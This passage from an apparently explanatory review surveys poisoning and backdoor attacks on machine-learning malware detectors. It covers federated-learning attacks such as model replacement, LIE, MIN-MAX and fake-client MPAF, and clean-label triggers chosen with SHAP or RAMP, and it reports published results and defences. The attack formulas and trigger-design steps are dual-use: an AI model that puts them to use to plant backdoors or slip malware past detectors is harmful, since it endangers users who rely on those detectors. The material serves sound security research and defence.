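Soomro and colleagues obtained a similar result with 20 clients and a smaller version of N-BaIoT, in which 53% of the samples are benign. In one set-up, half of the clients held only benign traffic, as might happen if their devices had never been infected. The table gives the accuracy of the shared detector under averaging, the trimmed mean and their own defence, SecureDyn-FL.

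| Attack | Averaging | Trimmed mean | SecureDyn-FL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.89% | 97.54% | 98.40% |
| Benign samples relabelled malicious | 98.57% | 46.36% | 96.01% |
| Malicious samples relabelled benign | 92.61% | 53.05% | 98.14% |
| All labels reversed | 83.85% | 47.98% | 96.94% |
| Scaled-up parameters | 46.39% | 45.95% | 98.23% |
| Identical malicious models | 46.01% | 72.54% | 99.01% |

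When attackers relabelled malicious traffic as benign, the trimmed mean produced a detector with an accuracy of 53.05% and an F1 score of zero. The detector classified everything as benign, so its accuracy was the share of benign samples in the data. It missed all the botnet traffic, while a detector trained with plain averaging missed about 14%. Only a minority of clients had both seen malicious traffic and labelled it correctly, and the trimming probably removed much of what they had learned.

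SecureDyn-FL uses an auditor that tracks each client's updates from round to round and rejects those that do not fit the usual patterns. The auditor works with encrypted updates, so the server never sees a client's parameters unencrypted. SecureDyn-FL's accuracy stayed above 96% in every reported test, although 7.4% of the malicious traffic still passed when attackers relabelled it as benign. Soomro and colleagues assumed that malicious clients do not cooperate with each other or adapt their attack to the defence, which makes the defender's task easier.

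### Model replacement

Malware authors gain more from a backdoor than from a detector that fails outright. Bagdasaryan and colleagues introduced model replacement, a way to plant a backdoor through federated learning.

In the downloader example from the invented app detector, the attacker wants to lower the weight for contacting a certain server from 0.9 to 0.4. If one client out of eight sends 0.4 and the others send 0.9, the average is 0.84, and most of the change is lost. If the client instead makes the change eight times as large, it sends 0.9 − 8 × 0.5 = −3.1, and the average is 0.4. By scaling the change to every parameter in the same way, the attacker can replace the shared model with one they trained themselves.

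Model cancelling also relies on oversized numbers, but it destroys what the detector has learned. In model replacement, the attacker first trains a model that does the ordinary job well and also has the backdoor, so accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly changes. Model replacement works best late in training, when honest clients' changes are too small to disturb the new model much.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested this attack on an image classifier and a program that predicts the next word in a sentence. One malicious participant, selected for a single round, could give the shared model a backdoor that worked every time. In a word-prediction test with 80,000 participants, eight malicious ones achieved a success rate of 50%. Attackers who could only corrupt their training data, without scaling up the resulting update, needed 400 malicious participants to reach the same rate. The backdoors also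 worked on unaltered inputs. For example, the image classifier could learn to label all cars with a racing stripe as birds. A comparable backdoor in a malware detector could respond to features that the attacker's malware already has.

The size of the scaled update reveals the attack. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) examines norm clipping, in which the server shrinks any update larger than a fixed overall size. An attacker can respond by training a backdoor whose update stays within the limit. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes model replacement as effective but less realistic in practice than a series of smaller malicious updates over several rounds. Later training may still erase such a backdoor, but according to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors last longer in the parameters that the model uses least.

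### Updates that resemble honest ones

Robust rules give attackers a reason to avoid extreme values. Suppose that seven honest clients send 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, whose median is 0.8. If an eighth client sends either −5.6 or 0.2, the median falls to 0.7. An attacker therefore gains nothing by sending −5.6 instead of 0.2, which is identical to a value from an honest client.

A shift of 0.1 in one parameter may not matter, but an attacker can shift every parameter of a network slightly and do so again in the next round. The attacker has more room for such shifts when honest clients differ more from one another. Fang and colleagues say the median and the trimmed mean remain vulnerable because of these differences. Attackers can also train their model both to contain the backdoor and to stay close to the models the server normally receives. Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed in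 2018 that such models could pass fairly sophisticated checks.

In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how few malicious clients an attacker needs if they know the aggregation rule and see all the honest updates before sending their own. They used an image classifier with 20 clients. A single malicious client planted a backdoor that worked 97% of the time against Krum and 90% of the time against a limit on update size. Two malicious clients achieved a 99.8% success rate against a rule that takes the median of group averages. The most resistant of the existing defences they tested failed against four.

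Under the condition given in Wang and colleagues' survey, Krum should withstand eight malicious clients out of 20. But the guarantee covers only convergence, meaning that training settles on a model that performs its main task, which a backdoored model also does. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that Krum could even make their attack more effective, because the server adopts one client's entire model and may pick the attacker's.

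Few real attackers will see every honest update in advance, so the figures from Fenaux and colleagues describe a worst case. They are still a better guide to a rule's limits than tests with random noise or reversed labels, which are not designed to evade the defence.

### Newer defences

Fang and colleagues argue that servers can keep using old rules, such as the median or the trimmed mean, if they first make the updates more alike. Their method, FoundationFL, finds the update farthest from the extreme values and adds several copies of it to the pool. The server then applies the chosen rule to the enlarged pool. In tests on six datasets with 12 attacks, this worked substantially better than existing defences. The copies give one client extra influence, which could be a disadvantage where each client has data from a different kind of device.

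Al-Masri (2026), in *FedTether*, looked for a rule the server could use without guessing which attack to expect. The experiments used an image classifier with ten clients, three of them malicious. When the attackers sent large random numbers, averaging gave 9% accuracy, no better than chance, while the median reached 71%. When they sent small, inconspicuous changes, averaging reached 68% and the median 49%. Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that keeps several clients' models, reached 73% under the random numbers but 39% under the small changes.

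FedTether measures how far each client's update lies from the median and reduces the weight of clear outliers only. If there are none, the result is the same as plain averaging. It reached 72% against the random numbers and 69% against the small changes. Al-Masri argues that an attacker who stays within the tolerated range can do no more harm than an unusual honest client, but did not test attackers who know the rule or work together. The argument is also more reassuring about general accuracy than about backdoors, because Fenaux and colleagues found that one client's permitted influence could be enough to plant a backdoor.

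Fenaux and colleagues propose combining two kinds of defence. A robust rule or an outlier check blocks updates that differ greatly from the rest. An attacker who makes smaller changes to get past it leaves a weaker backdoor, which the server can remove by briefly retraining the shared model on clean data. Their three best combinations withstood every attack they tried, with up to eight malicious clients out of 20.

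This defence needs clean data on the server; the main tests used 2,000 images, about 4% of the total. An operator could get such data by recording traffic from a few household devices of its own. Fang and colleagues object that an operator seldom knows what the clients' data look like, and that collecting examples from clients would undermine the privacy that federated learning is meant to protect. A small collection could also miss devices or malware that appear in only a few clients' data, which are the cases where sharing helps a detector most.

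## An Android malware detector trained across 200 clients

One malicious client in eight could ruin the household detector when the server simply averaged the parameters. In a federation of a million phones, an attacker would have to control 125,000 of them to reach that share. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (Bi, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested smaller shares on an Android malware detector trained across 200 simulated clients. Attackers who controlled 1% of the clients lowered its accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. This is the main evidence that poisoning shared training is harder than small simulations suggest, although the paper tested only attacks on overall accuracy.

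### Apps, clients and rounds

The detector is a neural network that reads an app's opcodes, the elementary instructions in its compiled code, in the order they appear. Bi and colleagues took 4,255 malicious apps from the Drebin collection and added 4,255 benign apps from two other sources, after checking that no scanner on VirusTotal flagged the benign ones. They kept a tenth of the apps for testing and divided the rest unequally among the 200 clients, with an average of about 38 each.

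Training ran for up to 500 rounds. In each round, the server picked 20 of the 200 clients, each of them trained the detector on its own apps, and the server averaged their updates. Without an attack, the shared detector was 98.5% accurate, compared with 99.4% for one trained on all the apps in one place. A second set-up had 20 clients that took part in every round, like antivirus companies that want to learn from each other's malware without sharing it. Bi and colleagues ran the same experiments on a language model with 167 million parameters that detects spam text messages.

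Bi and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the shared model, since every client receives it, but doesn't know the aggregation rule and can't see honest clients' updates. Sending false updates requires full control of a phone, and they consider it unrealistic for anyone to control more than 1% of the clients. They set the limit for corrupted training data at 5%, because corrupting data takes less access. For example, a spammer could send well-disguised messages to many phones and hope that the owners leave them unmarked, so that the phones train on them as harmless messages.

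One percent of 200 clients is two. If the server picks clients at random, 81% of the rounds include neither of them.

### Three attacks that imitate honest updates

Bi and colleagues tested three ways of crafting false updates, all of which keep the update close to what honest clients send. In LIE, short for "a little is enough", the attacker estimates the average μ and the standard deviation σ of the honest values for each parameter and sends

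w = μ − zσ

or the same with a plus sign, where z is a small number. In the earlier example of seven honest clients, whose values ran from 0.2 to 1.4, the average is 0.8 and the standard deviation 0.4, so with z = 0.5 the attacker sends 0.6. *A Little Is Enough* (2019), which introduced the method, showed that such limited changes to many parameters can disrupt shared training or plant a backdoor.

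*Manipulating the Byzantine* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021) introduced MIN-MAX and MIN-SUM to do more damage while still avoiding detection. The attacker starts from an average of honest updates and moves it in a harmful direction, such as the opposite of the one honest training is taking, until it reaches a distance limit. In MIN-MAX, the false update may be no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. In MIN-SUM, the sum of its squared distances to all the honest updates may not exceed the largest such sum for an honest update. This is equivalent to being no farther from the honest average than the most distant honest update is. In the example with seven values, both limits let the attacker send 0.2. On one image classifier, attacks of this kind reduced accuracy by 44.5%, compared with 30% for LIE.

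In Bi and colleagues' tests, the attacker sees only the updates that the compromised phones would have sent without the attack. An attacker with two phones therefore has very little data for estimating how much honest updates vary. An attacker who controlled one percent of a million phones could estimate this much better.

### How much accuracy the attacks cost

The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points under plain averaging. "False updates" is the largest loss from LIE, MIN-MAX or MIN-SUM. "Labels flipped" means the malicious clients reversed all their labels.

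| Malicious clients | Malware detector, false updates | Malware detector, labels flipped | Spam detector, false updates | Spam detector, labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.14 | 0.02 | 1.52 | 0.08 |
| 5% | 0.73 | 0.06 | 1.77 | 0.14 |
| 10% | 0.49 | 0.93 | 1.75 | 0.32 |
| 20% | 0.49 | 2.00 | 1.80 | 9.68 |
| 30% | 0.53 | 3.25 | 2.41 | 41.83 |
| 40% | 1.76 | 8.01 | 2.01 | 98.58 |

When up to 30% of clients send false updates, the effect on the malware detector is too small to distinguish from chance. The test set contains about 851 apps, so each app accounts for 0.12 percentage points of accuracy. The loss of 0.14 points with 1% of clients attacking therefore amounts to roughly one more misclassified app. In several tests the detector did slightly better under attack. Its accuracy rose by 0.22 points, for example, when 1% of clients used MIN-SUM.

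Label flipping did more harm once the attackers controlled a fifth of the clients. The figure of 3.25 points at 30% of clients is uncertain, because its standard deviation is 3.41. Flipping every label is also hard to carry out, because an attacker who can only send files to a phone cannot control what else is on it. When 40% of the clients had a quarter of their labels flipped, the detector lost only 1.2 points.

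Label flipping harmed the spam detector far more, lowering its accuracy by nearly 42 points at 30%. The reported loss of 98.58 points at 40% probably reflects a failed training run, because it would leave an accuracy of zero on a test set that is half spam, where a detector that always gave the same verdict would score 50%.

Robust aggregation rules helped the spam detector considerably. At 30% label flipping, the trimmed mean reduced its loss to 5.1 points and Multi-Krum to 2.4. With no attackers, however, the rules lowered the malware detector's accuracy from 98.5% under averaging to 97.3% under the trimmed mean and 97.7% under Multi-Krum. Both drops were larger than those caused by any of the attacks at 1%. Bi and colleagues still recommend Multi-Krum as a default, because its drop in accuracy is small and it shortened the malware detector's training.

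### Uneven labels

In these tests, each client had a similar mix of malicious and benign apps. The mix varies more across real phones, so Bi and colleagues also tested a split where some clients held mostly malware and others mostly benign apps. With 1% of the clients malicious, the loss stayed below 0.9 points. The detector became much more fragile with larger shares of malicious clients, as the losses below show.

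| Malicious clients | Attack | Averaging | Trimmed mean | Multi-Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | MIN-MAX | 2.05 | 3.13 | 1.64 |
| 20% | MIN-SUM | 1.45 | 15.62 | 1.54 |
| 30% | MIN-MAX | 10.25 | 47.21 | 45.75 |
| 30% | MIN-SUM | 31.48 | 47.98 | 1.56 |

A loss of 48 points leaves the detector no better than random guessing. The half-point loss at 30% in the first table therefore depends on clients having similar data. The trimmed mean worsened the results in all four rows, much as it did for Soomro and colleagues when half of their clients held only benign traffic.

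The spam detector lost less than 4 points to these two attacks at 30%, so it withstood them better than the malware detector did. Bi and colleagues suggest that its much larger number of parameters may explain this, though any such protection did not extend to flipped labels.

### Old malware and newer benign apps

The malicious apps date from 2010 to 2012. The benign apps are newer, with 1,645 from 2015 to 2017 and the other 2,610 from 2020 or 2022 (the paper gives both years). Android and the tools for writing apps changed a great deal in between, and such changes affect the compiled code the detector reads. The detector may therefore have learned partly to tell old apps from new ones, which would be easier than recognising malware.

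This is an inference, since Bi and colleagues did not test malicious and benign apps of the same age. It would help explain why the detector tolerated so many false labels. If two classes differ in many obvious ways, a modest change to the parameters moves few apps across the threshold. A detector that had to separate new malware from new benign apps would have more borderline cases, so attackers might find it easier to influence. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that their data may differ from current apps, and say they could not find a collection that was both recent and balanced.

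### One family among 133

Bi and colleagues chose attacks on overall accuracy because they consider them harder to carry out and more destructive, and left targeted attacks to future work. *CARVY-FL* (2026), by contrast, treats backdoors as the more serious threat because they are hard to detect.

The accuracy figures could not have shown whether an attack made the detector miss a single malware family. The malicious apps belong to 133 families, so the test set contains about three apps from each on average. Missing every app from a family of that size would lower accuracy by less than 0.4 points, and Bi and colleagues saw at least that much variation between attacks that had no clear effect.

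In experiments that didn't involve malware, other researchers have found that targeted attacks need few clients. Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) showed in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* that a small percentage of participants with flipped labels can seriously damage the model's performance on the classes they target, with little effect on the others. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020) describes an experiment by Bhagoji and colleagues in which a single malicious client made the shared model misclassify a chosen input.

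A malware detector could be especially vulnerable to such attacks if each malware family reaches only a few phones. In one test without attackers, Bi and colleagues gave each of the 200 clients malware from a single family. There were 133 families, so each family went to only one or two clients. An attacker controlling two clients, or 1% of the federation, could then match or outnumber the honest clients that had malware from a given family. Nobody has tested this on the Android detector.

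### How many clients can an attacker control?

Bi and colleagues took their limits from *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021), two of whose authors worked at Google. Many attack papers assume that up to a quarter of the clients are malicious. For Gboard, Google's keyboard app with about a billion installations, a quarter would be 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that no attacker could afford this, and that simple defences are enough against realistic shares of malicious clients. They also consider false updates unlikely in a federation of banks or hospitals, where contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain the software.

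Shejwalkar and colleagues found that even a small share of malicious clients can do harm. When just 0.01% of clients sent false updates to a server that used plain averaging, accuracy fell from 83.4% to 73.4% on one image dataset, from 86.6% to 82.9% on another, and from 85.4% to 76.4% on shopping records. These losses are far larger than those Bi and colleagues measured with 1% of clients. One likely reason is that LIE, MIN-MAX and MIN-SUM keep their updates small to get past a robust rule, so they do much less damage than they could when the server accepts updates of any size. The Android results therefore do not show that plain averaging is safe when 1% of clients are malicious. With robust rules, Shejwalkar and colleagues found that even 1% of clients usually lowered accuracy by less than one point. Limiting the size of updates protected the model equally well and took little computation.

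The 1% limit also assumes that the attacker has to break into real phones. Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, point out that an attacker can instead register fake ones. Free software can imitate many Android devices on a single computer, and the attacker has full control of each of them. Fake clients have no genuine data, so Cao and Gong designed an attack that needs none. The attacker picks a useless model w′, such as one with random parameters, and in every round each fake client sends

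update = λ(w′ − w)

where w is the current shared model and λ a large number. Each update pulls the shared model towards the useless one. The direction stays consistent from round to round, whereas random noise pushes the model in different directions that largely cancel out.

Cao and Gong tested MPAF with 1,000 genuine clients on two image datasets and a set of shopping records, but not on malware data. Ten fake clients reduced a model trained with plain averaging to random guessing. When the server used the trimmed mean instead, 100 fake clients reduced accuracy on the shopping records by 32%, even though the server was given the exact number of fake clients. When the server combined the trimmed mean with a limit on the size of each update, accuracy on pictures of clothing still fell from 85% to 68%.

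Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) object in *XFED* that a server may detect fake clients if it verifies them. A security company could also make each fake client more expensive by admitting only phones with a paid subscription. They propose that an attacker instead gain a large share of the clients with malware that infects many phones and poisons their updates without further contact with the attacker. Earlier attacks usually require malicious clients to coordinate, which creates traffic that could expose them, but in XFED each infected phone works alone. It observes how much the shared model changes between rounds, uses this to estimate how much honest updates vary, and reverses its own update by about that amount.

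XFED worked well against most defences on six datasets, but none contained malware. Four held images, and the others held shopping records and phone-sensor readings. With 20% of the clients malicious, a classifier of handwritten digits lost 81 points under averaging and 12.5 under Multi-Krum. Five of the defences failed with only 5% malicious. That is still five times the limit that Bi and colleagues set, so XFED challenges that limit only if infecting 5% of the phones is realistic. A malware author may be better placed to do so than most attackers, since malware authors already infect phones, but these phones run the detector that the malware has to evade.

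The most reliable defence in these tests was FLTrust, in which the server trains on a small clean dataset of its own and gives more weight to clients whose updates point in a similar direction to the server's update. The digit classifier lost 7 points with it. A security company can use its labelled apps as the clean dataset, but they need to resemble the apps on its customers' phones. On the shopping records, a badly unbalanced clean dataset lowered accuracy from 74% to 62% even without an attack. Bi and colleagues saw a similar mismatch with a detector trained on another public malware collection, which scored 98.7% on test apps from that collection but caught only 39% of the malware in their main test set.

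### Votes instead of averages

The way a server combines models can matter more than the number of attackers. *BRFID* (Muallem, Kausar and colleagues, 2026) trained an intrusion detector across three clients, one of them malicious. Its public dataset of network traffic includes denial-of-service attacks and password guessing, but no malware files. Each client trained 100 decision trees, and the server pooled all 300 into one detector that decides by vote. The malicious client reversed up to 60% of its labels, yet the pooled detector's accuracy stayed within 0.02 percentage points of 99.96%, because the 200 trees from honest clients outvoted the 100 from the malicious one.

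Muallem and colleagues ran the experiment only once and expect averaging to give worse results. They also found that the accuracy of the malicious client's own trees fell to 97.65% with 40% of the labels reversed and to 84.33% with 60%. An accuracy of 84.33% is surprisingly high for a model trained on mostly wrong labels. They suggest that a server could detect such clients by testing every client's model on a shared set of examples. This would work against attackers who damage their own models as badly as this one did, but a client that mislabelled a single small malware family would score almost as well as an honest one.

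## Backdoors planted through harmless-looking training files

An attacker must join shared training to send false updates, but most vendors train their detectors themselves, on files that come partly from strangers. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor just by supplying some of those files, even without controlling their labels. In one test, marked benign programs made up 1% of the training data, and the detector then missed more than 99.9% of the malware with the same mark. The attack was much weaker when the researchers used only marks that they could add to programs without breaking them.

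### How correctly labelled files can plant a backdoor

In the clean-label attack that Severi and colleagues studied, the attacker submits benign programs that carry a trigger. VirusTotal's scanners correctly find them harmless, and the vendor trains its detector on them with the correct label. The attacker therefore doesn't need to get malware labeled "benign", which would require fooling many of the scanners at once. Later the attacker adds the same trigger to malware so that the detector misses it.

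The effect is easiest to follow in a simple detector that adds up weights and converts the sum into a probability p that the file is malicious. After each training file, the training algorithm adjusts the weight w of every feature present in that file:

new w = old w − η × (p − y)

Here y is 1 for a malicious file and 0 for a benign one, and η is the step size, as in masked retraining. In the invented app detector, the trigger string's weight starts at zero. Only the attacker's benign files contain the string, so y is 0 whenever it appears, and each of those steps lowers its weight. The files' other features also occur in many ordinary files, and training on those pushes the other features' weights back. With enough of the attacker's files, the trigger's weight becomes so negative that it outweighs the signs of malware in a malicious file.

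The formula also shows why clean-label attacks are difficult. A good detector already gives most benign files a low p, so training on them changes little. The first step in the trigger's weight is tiny when p is 0.02 and more than 40 times as large when p is 0.85. An attacker who could label malware as benign would get large steps from almost every file. An attacker who can't control labels does best with benign files that the detector mistakes for malware, and several later attacks depend on such files.

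### Choosing the trigger with SHAP

Severi and colleagues built their triggers by assigning chosen values to a few features the detector already used. To find which features and values mattered, they used SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a method that divides a model's score for one file among the file's features.

SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work. The rule adds the features one at a time and records how much each changes the score. The change can depend on the order, so the rule averages it over all possible orders. Suppose an app scores 1 if it only sends texts, 4 if it also has root access, and 0 otherwise. If texting is added first, it contributes 1 and root access contributes 3. If root access is added first, it contributes 0 and texting contributes 4. The averages are 2.5 for texting and 1.5 for root access, which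 add up to the score of 4. In a malware detector, a feature with a positive SHAP value pushed the verdict towards "malicious", and one with a negative value pushed it towards "benign".

The researchers used these values to design two kinds of trigger. For an independent trigger, they chose the features with the most influence in either direction and gave each one a value that was rare, or common but unimportant to past verdicts. Once they had set three or four features, no existing file had the same combination, so it would appear only in the attacker's files.

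To build a combined trigger, they took the feature and value that pointed most strongly to a benign file, discarded all files without that value, and chose the next feature from the files that remained. Even with 32 features, hundreds or thousands of real benign programs shared the finished combination. This makes the marked files hard to spot, but the trigger is also partly a form of evasion, because its features make a file look benign even without poisoning.

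### Results on Windows programs

The main tests used EMBER, an earlier version of the EMBER2024 collection, which describes each program with 2,351 features. The training set had 600,000 files, half of them malicious. Severi and colleagues trained a LightGBM detector with 100 trees and a neural network with four layers, and repeated each attack five times. They tested only malware that the intact detector had caught, so detection started at 100%. The table shows how much of the marked malware the poisoned detectors still caught. The independent triggers here used common, unimportant values.

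| Detector | Features in the trigger | Marked share of training data | Detected, independent trigger | Detected, combined trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 8 | 0.25% | 30.9% | 49.5% |
| LightGBM | 8 | 1% | 2.8% | 23.7% |
| LightGBM | 16 | 1% | 0.02% | 0.06% |
| Neural network | 16 | 1% | 36.8% | 11.1% |
| Neural network | 32 | 1% | 20.4% | 5.1% |
| Neural network | 128 | 1% | 1.7% | 0.8% |

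Clean accuracy stayed within about 0.1 percentage points of its original level.

The figures for the combined trigger probably overstate what the poisoning achieved. In *Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities*, Tian, Qiu and colleagues (2023) rebuilt these triggers for a similar neural network and tested them with and without poisoning. A combined trigger with 16 features cut detection to 19% without poisoning, while the independent triggers had no effect until the network had trained on marked files.

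The attacker does not need a copy of the vendor's detector, but has to know which features it uses. When Severi and colleagues designed a 16-feature trigger on the neural network and used it against LightGBM, detection of marked malware fell by about 82 points. Designing a trigger with only a fifth of the training data changed the result by about four points.

### Triggers in working files

In these tests, the researchers changed the numbers that the detector received, not the programs themselves. Real programs allow far fewer changes. Most EMBER features compress long lists, such as all the text strings in a file, into a fixed set of numbers that an attacker cannot easily set to chosen values, and other features depend on each other. Severi and colleagues could control only 17 features.

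When triggers could use only these features and 1% of the training data was marked, the LightGBM detector still caught 56% to 59% of the malware with independent triggers and 83% with a combined trigger. These figures come from the runs used to test defences. A weaker attacker, who used a combined trigger and had a different model and a fifth of the training data, lowered detection by only 11 points, or by 40 points when 4% of the data was marked.

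The researchers also tried to add triggers to 100 benign and 100 malicious programs and ran them in a sandbox, an isolated system for observing what software does. Of the benign programs, 75 could carry the LightGBM trigger, and all of them still behaved harmlessly. Of the malicious programs, 93 behaved maliciously before the trigger was added, and 47 carried it and still did. Most of the programs that could not carry the trigger were already larger than the file size it required. The loss of a quarter of the benign programs hardly matters, because an attacker can choose which ones to submit. Losing half the malware is a bigger problem, although an attacker who writes new malware can design it to fit the trigger.

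Attacks on other file types worked about as well as the better of these. One targeted a random forest, in which many decision trees vote, trained on Contagio, a collection of 10,000 PDF files with 135 features each. When 1.5% of the training data carried a 30-feature trigger, the detector caught 21% of the marked malware on average. The results varied widely when fewer files were marked, perhaps because the collection is small and the editing software failed on some files.

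For Android, Severi and colleagues used the Drebin collection and the same kind of linear detector that Arp and colleagues used. Their trigger only added to the permissions and hardware that an app declares, so the app still worked. When 2% of the training data carried 30 such additions, the detector caught 43% of the malware carrying the trigger, and its accuracy on apps without the trigger changed by no more than 0.03 points.

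### Cleaning the training data

A vendor can look for marked files before training. Severi and colleagues tested three ways to do this on 6,000 marked files among about 300,000 benign ones:

- Spectral signatures looks for the direction in which the files differ most and removes those that lie farthest along it, in this case 15% of the benign files.
- Activation clustering groups examples by how a neural network's inner units respond to them, since poisoned examples may form a group of their own. LightGBM has no such units, so the researchers adapted the idea and grouped files by their features.
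- An isolation forest splits the data at random many times. A file that is alone after only a few splits is unusual and therefore suspicious.

They applied all three to the 32 most influential features because they assumed an attacker would choose from those. The table gives the results for LightGBM with the 17-feature triggers.

| Trigger | Cleaning method | Marked files removed | Benign files removed | Marked malware detected before | After |
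|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Spectral signatures | 961 | 44,999 | 56% | 67% |
| Independent | Clustering | 3,372 | 93,430 | 56% | 71% |
| Independent | Isolation forest | 6,000 | 11,480 | 56% | 99% |
| Combined | Spectral signatures | 328 | 45,000 | 83% | 79% |
| Combined | Clustering | 1,607 | 115,282 | 83% | 84% |
| Combined | Isolation forest | 204 | 8,927 | 83% | 84% |

The isolation forest found every file with an independent trigger but also removed about 4% of the vendor's benign files. When it used all the features instead of 32, it found only about 1% of the marked files. Spectral signatures removed 16% of the files with independent triggers and 15% of the benign ones, which is hardly better than removing files at random.

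No method reliably found the combined trigger, and Severi and colleagues conclude that defending against such attacks is extremely difficult. But that trigger did little damage in these runs. Even without any cleaning, the detector caught 83% of the marked malware. The isolation forest could find the more damaging triggers.

### Networks that read raw bytes

Some detectors learn which patterns matter directly from a program's bytes, without prepared features. D’Onghia, Di Cesare and colleagues (2023) attacked two such detectors, the neural networks MalConv and AvastNet, in *Lookin’ Out My Backdoor! Investigating Backdooring Attacks Against DL-driven Malware Detectors*. They trained both on 500,000 programs and then updated them with about 64,000 more, including benign programs marked with a random sequence of bytes.

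MalConv barely learned the trigger. At most 8.5% of the marked malware passed, even when marked files made up 30% of the training data. AvastNet was somewhat more vulnerable. With a 175-byte trigger, 32% of the marked malware passed when marked files made up 30% of the training data. With a 2,000-byte trigger, 39% passed when they made up 5%, but less passed when they made up more.

When D'Onghia and colleagues also controlled the labels and could label marked malware benign, about 90% of marked malware got past both networks. The networks could therefore learn the trigger, but correctly labelled files did little to make them learn it.

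Several differences help explain why Severi and colleagues had more success, although D'Onghia and colleagues advise against comparing the two studies directly. Severi and colleagues chose features that already influenced the detector, whereas random bytes start with no influence. A detector with prepared features also receives each one separately, while D'Onghia and colleagues' networks scan the whole file and pass on only the strongest responses, a step that the researchers suspect filters out the trigger. The networks had also finished their main training before the marked files were introduced, so they probably already classified most of those files correctly.

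Their negative result applies only to simple triggers. They also designed a trigger that is a pattern in the network's internal responses, which different bytes can produce in different files. An attacker who knew all of MalConv's parameters could get all 4,000 marked malware samples past the detector by marking 0.1% of the training data. An attacker who knew only the network's design got 32% past it by marking 9% of the data. Keeping the parameters secret therefore protected MalConv much better than it protected the LightGBM detector.

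### Benign files that resemble malware

Severi and colleagues put their triggers into benign files without selecting the files that would be most useful for the attack. Tian and colleagues selected the files that, by the detector's measure, least resembled other benign software. They also chose trigger values from sparse ranges, where few ordinary files have values that could weaken the learned association between the trigger and the benign label.

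This greatly reduced the number of files needed. With a four-feature trigger, thirty marked files, or 0.01% of the benign training files in EMBER, cut a neural network's detection of marked malware to 0.2%. The trigger had no effect without the poisoning. In a test with 16 features, one marked file was enough. If the same share worked on the EMBER2024 training set, an attacker would need about 130 files, compared with 26,000 for one percent.

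Tian and colleagues found that adding large numbers of typical benign files made the backdoor less effective. This may explain why, in the earlier study, the neural network detected 21% of malware with a 16-feature independent trigger when there were 3,000 marked files, but 54% when there were 12,000.

Tian and colleagues' attack also lost little effectiveness under realistic limits. They restricted the trigger to 16 features that they could change in working programs and drew the marked files from data the vendor had not used. Thirty marked files still cut the neural network's detection to 0.02%. In a sandbox test, about 85% of the edited Windows programs kept working. The attack was relatively ineffective against LightGBM, even with thousands of marked files. Android detectors needed more files or larger triggers than the Windows network because Drebin-style features are only present or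 absent, which leaves no rare values to exploit. With a four-feature trigger, ten marked apps reduced detection to 53%, and 1,000 reduced it to 1.4%.

Five of the eight existing defences they tried failed completely, and the others worked on only some datasets or greatly reduced clean accuracy. Their own defence removes the sparse ranges by pulling extreme values back to a limit and merging ranges that contain few files. On EMBER, this lowered clean accuracy by about 0.1 points, and small numbers of marked files no longer planted a backdoor. With more than 2,000 marked files, the detector still caught about 40% of the marked malware. The defence helped less on Android, where a vendor can only drop rare features.

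*RAMP* (Xin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to networks that read raw bytes. The attacker makes benign programs that resemble malware instead of searching for them. RAMP alters parts of a benign program that do not affect its behavior, repeatedly checking the current detector's score, until the detector classifies the program as malicious. The attacker adds the trigger only after this step. Attackers also use this technique in reverse to evade detection, altering malware until the detector classifies it as benign.

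When 1% of the files in an update were marked with a random trigger alone, 5% of marked malware got past MalConv, which fits the findings of D'Onghia and colleagues. RAMP raised this to between 65% and 73%, depending on where it placed the changes. These are averages over five runs that varied widely, with standard deviations of about 20 points. Against MalConvGCG, a newer version of the network, RAMP raised the figure only from 10% to 14%. But when Xin and colleagues combined RAMP with a more elaborate trigger from earlier research, over 99% of marked malware got past MalConvGCG, compared with 65% for that trigger alone. Accuracy on unmarked files hardly changed in any of these tests.

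The attack fails if scanners mistake the altered programs for malware. Xin and colleagues checked 100 programs from each version of RAMP on VirusTotal, and only 1% had enough detections to count as malicious under the EMBER2024 rule. But the programs averaged about half a detection each, and a vendor using that rule would discard any program with one to four detections. The researchers confirmed only that the altered programs still had a valid file structure, and did not run them.

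A defence that looks for examples a network learns unusually quickly found none of RAMP's 320 marked files, probably because RAMP makes them hard to learn. The same property could expose the files, since the vendor's own detector classifies them as malicious while nearly all outside scanners classify them as harmless. Vendors have good reason both to examine such disagreements and to train on the files involved. D'Onghia and colleagues expect vendors to favour false alarms when choosing files for an update, because they want to correct those errors.

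### Effective triggers and hidden triggers

Severi and colleagues' combined trigger was hard to find but weak in working programs. In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) examined whether a trigger can be both strong and hard to find. They kept the trigger's features fixed and compared eight rules for choosing those features' values. They trained LightGBM detectors on samples from EMBER 2018 and from the 64-bit Windows programs in EMBER2024, and marked 1% of the training data with the trigger.

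The table shows results for marked files that resemble malware. "Passed" is the share of marked malware that the poisoned detector classified as benign, and "found" is the share of marked training files that an isolation forest caught.

| How the values were chosen | EMBER 2018: passed | Found | EMBER2024: passed | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare values | 98% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Common values with little influence | 99% | 99.7% | 99% | 100% |
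| Combined trigger | 87% | 0% | 72% | 3% |
| Little influence, and often found together | 79% | 1% | 99% | 10% |
| High values (95th percentile) | 94% | 6% | 93% | 29% |

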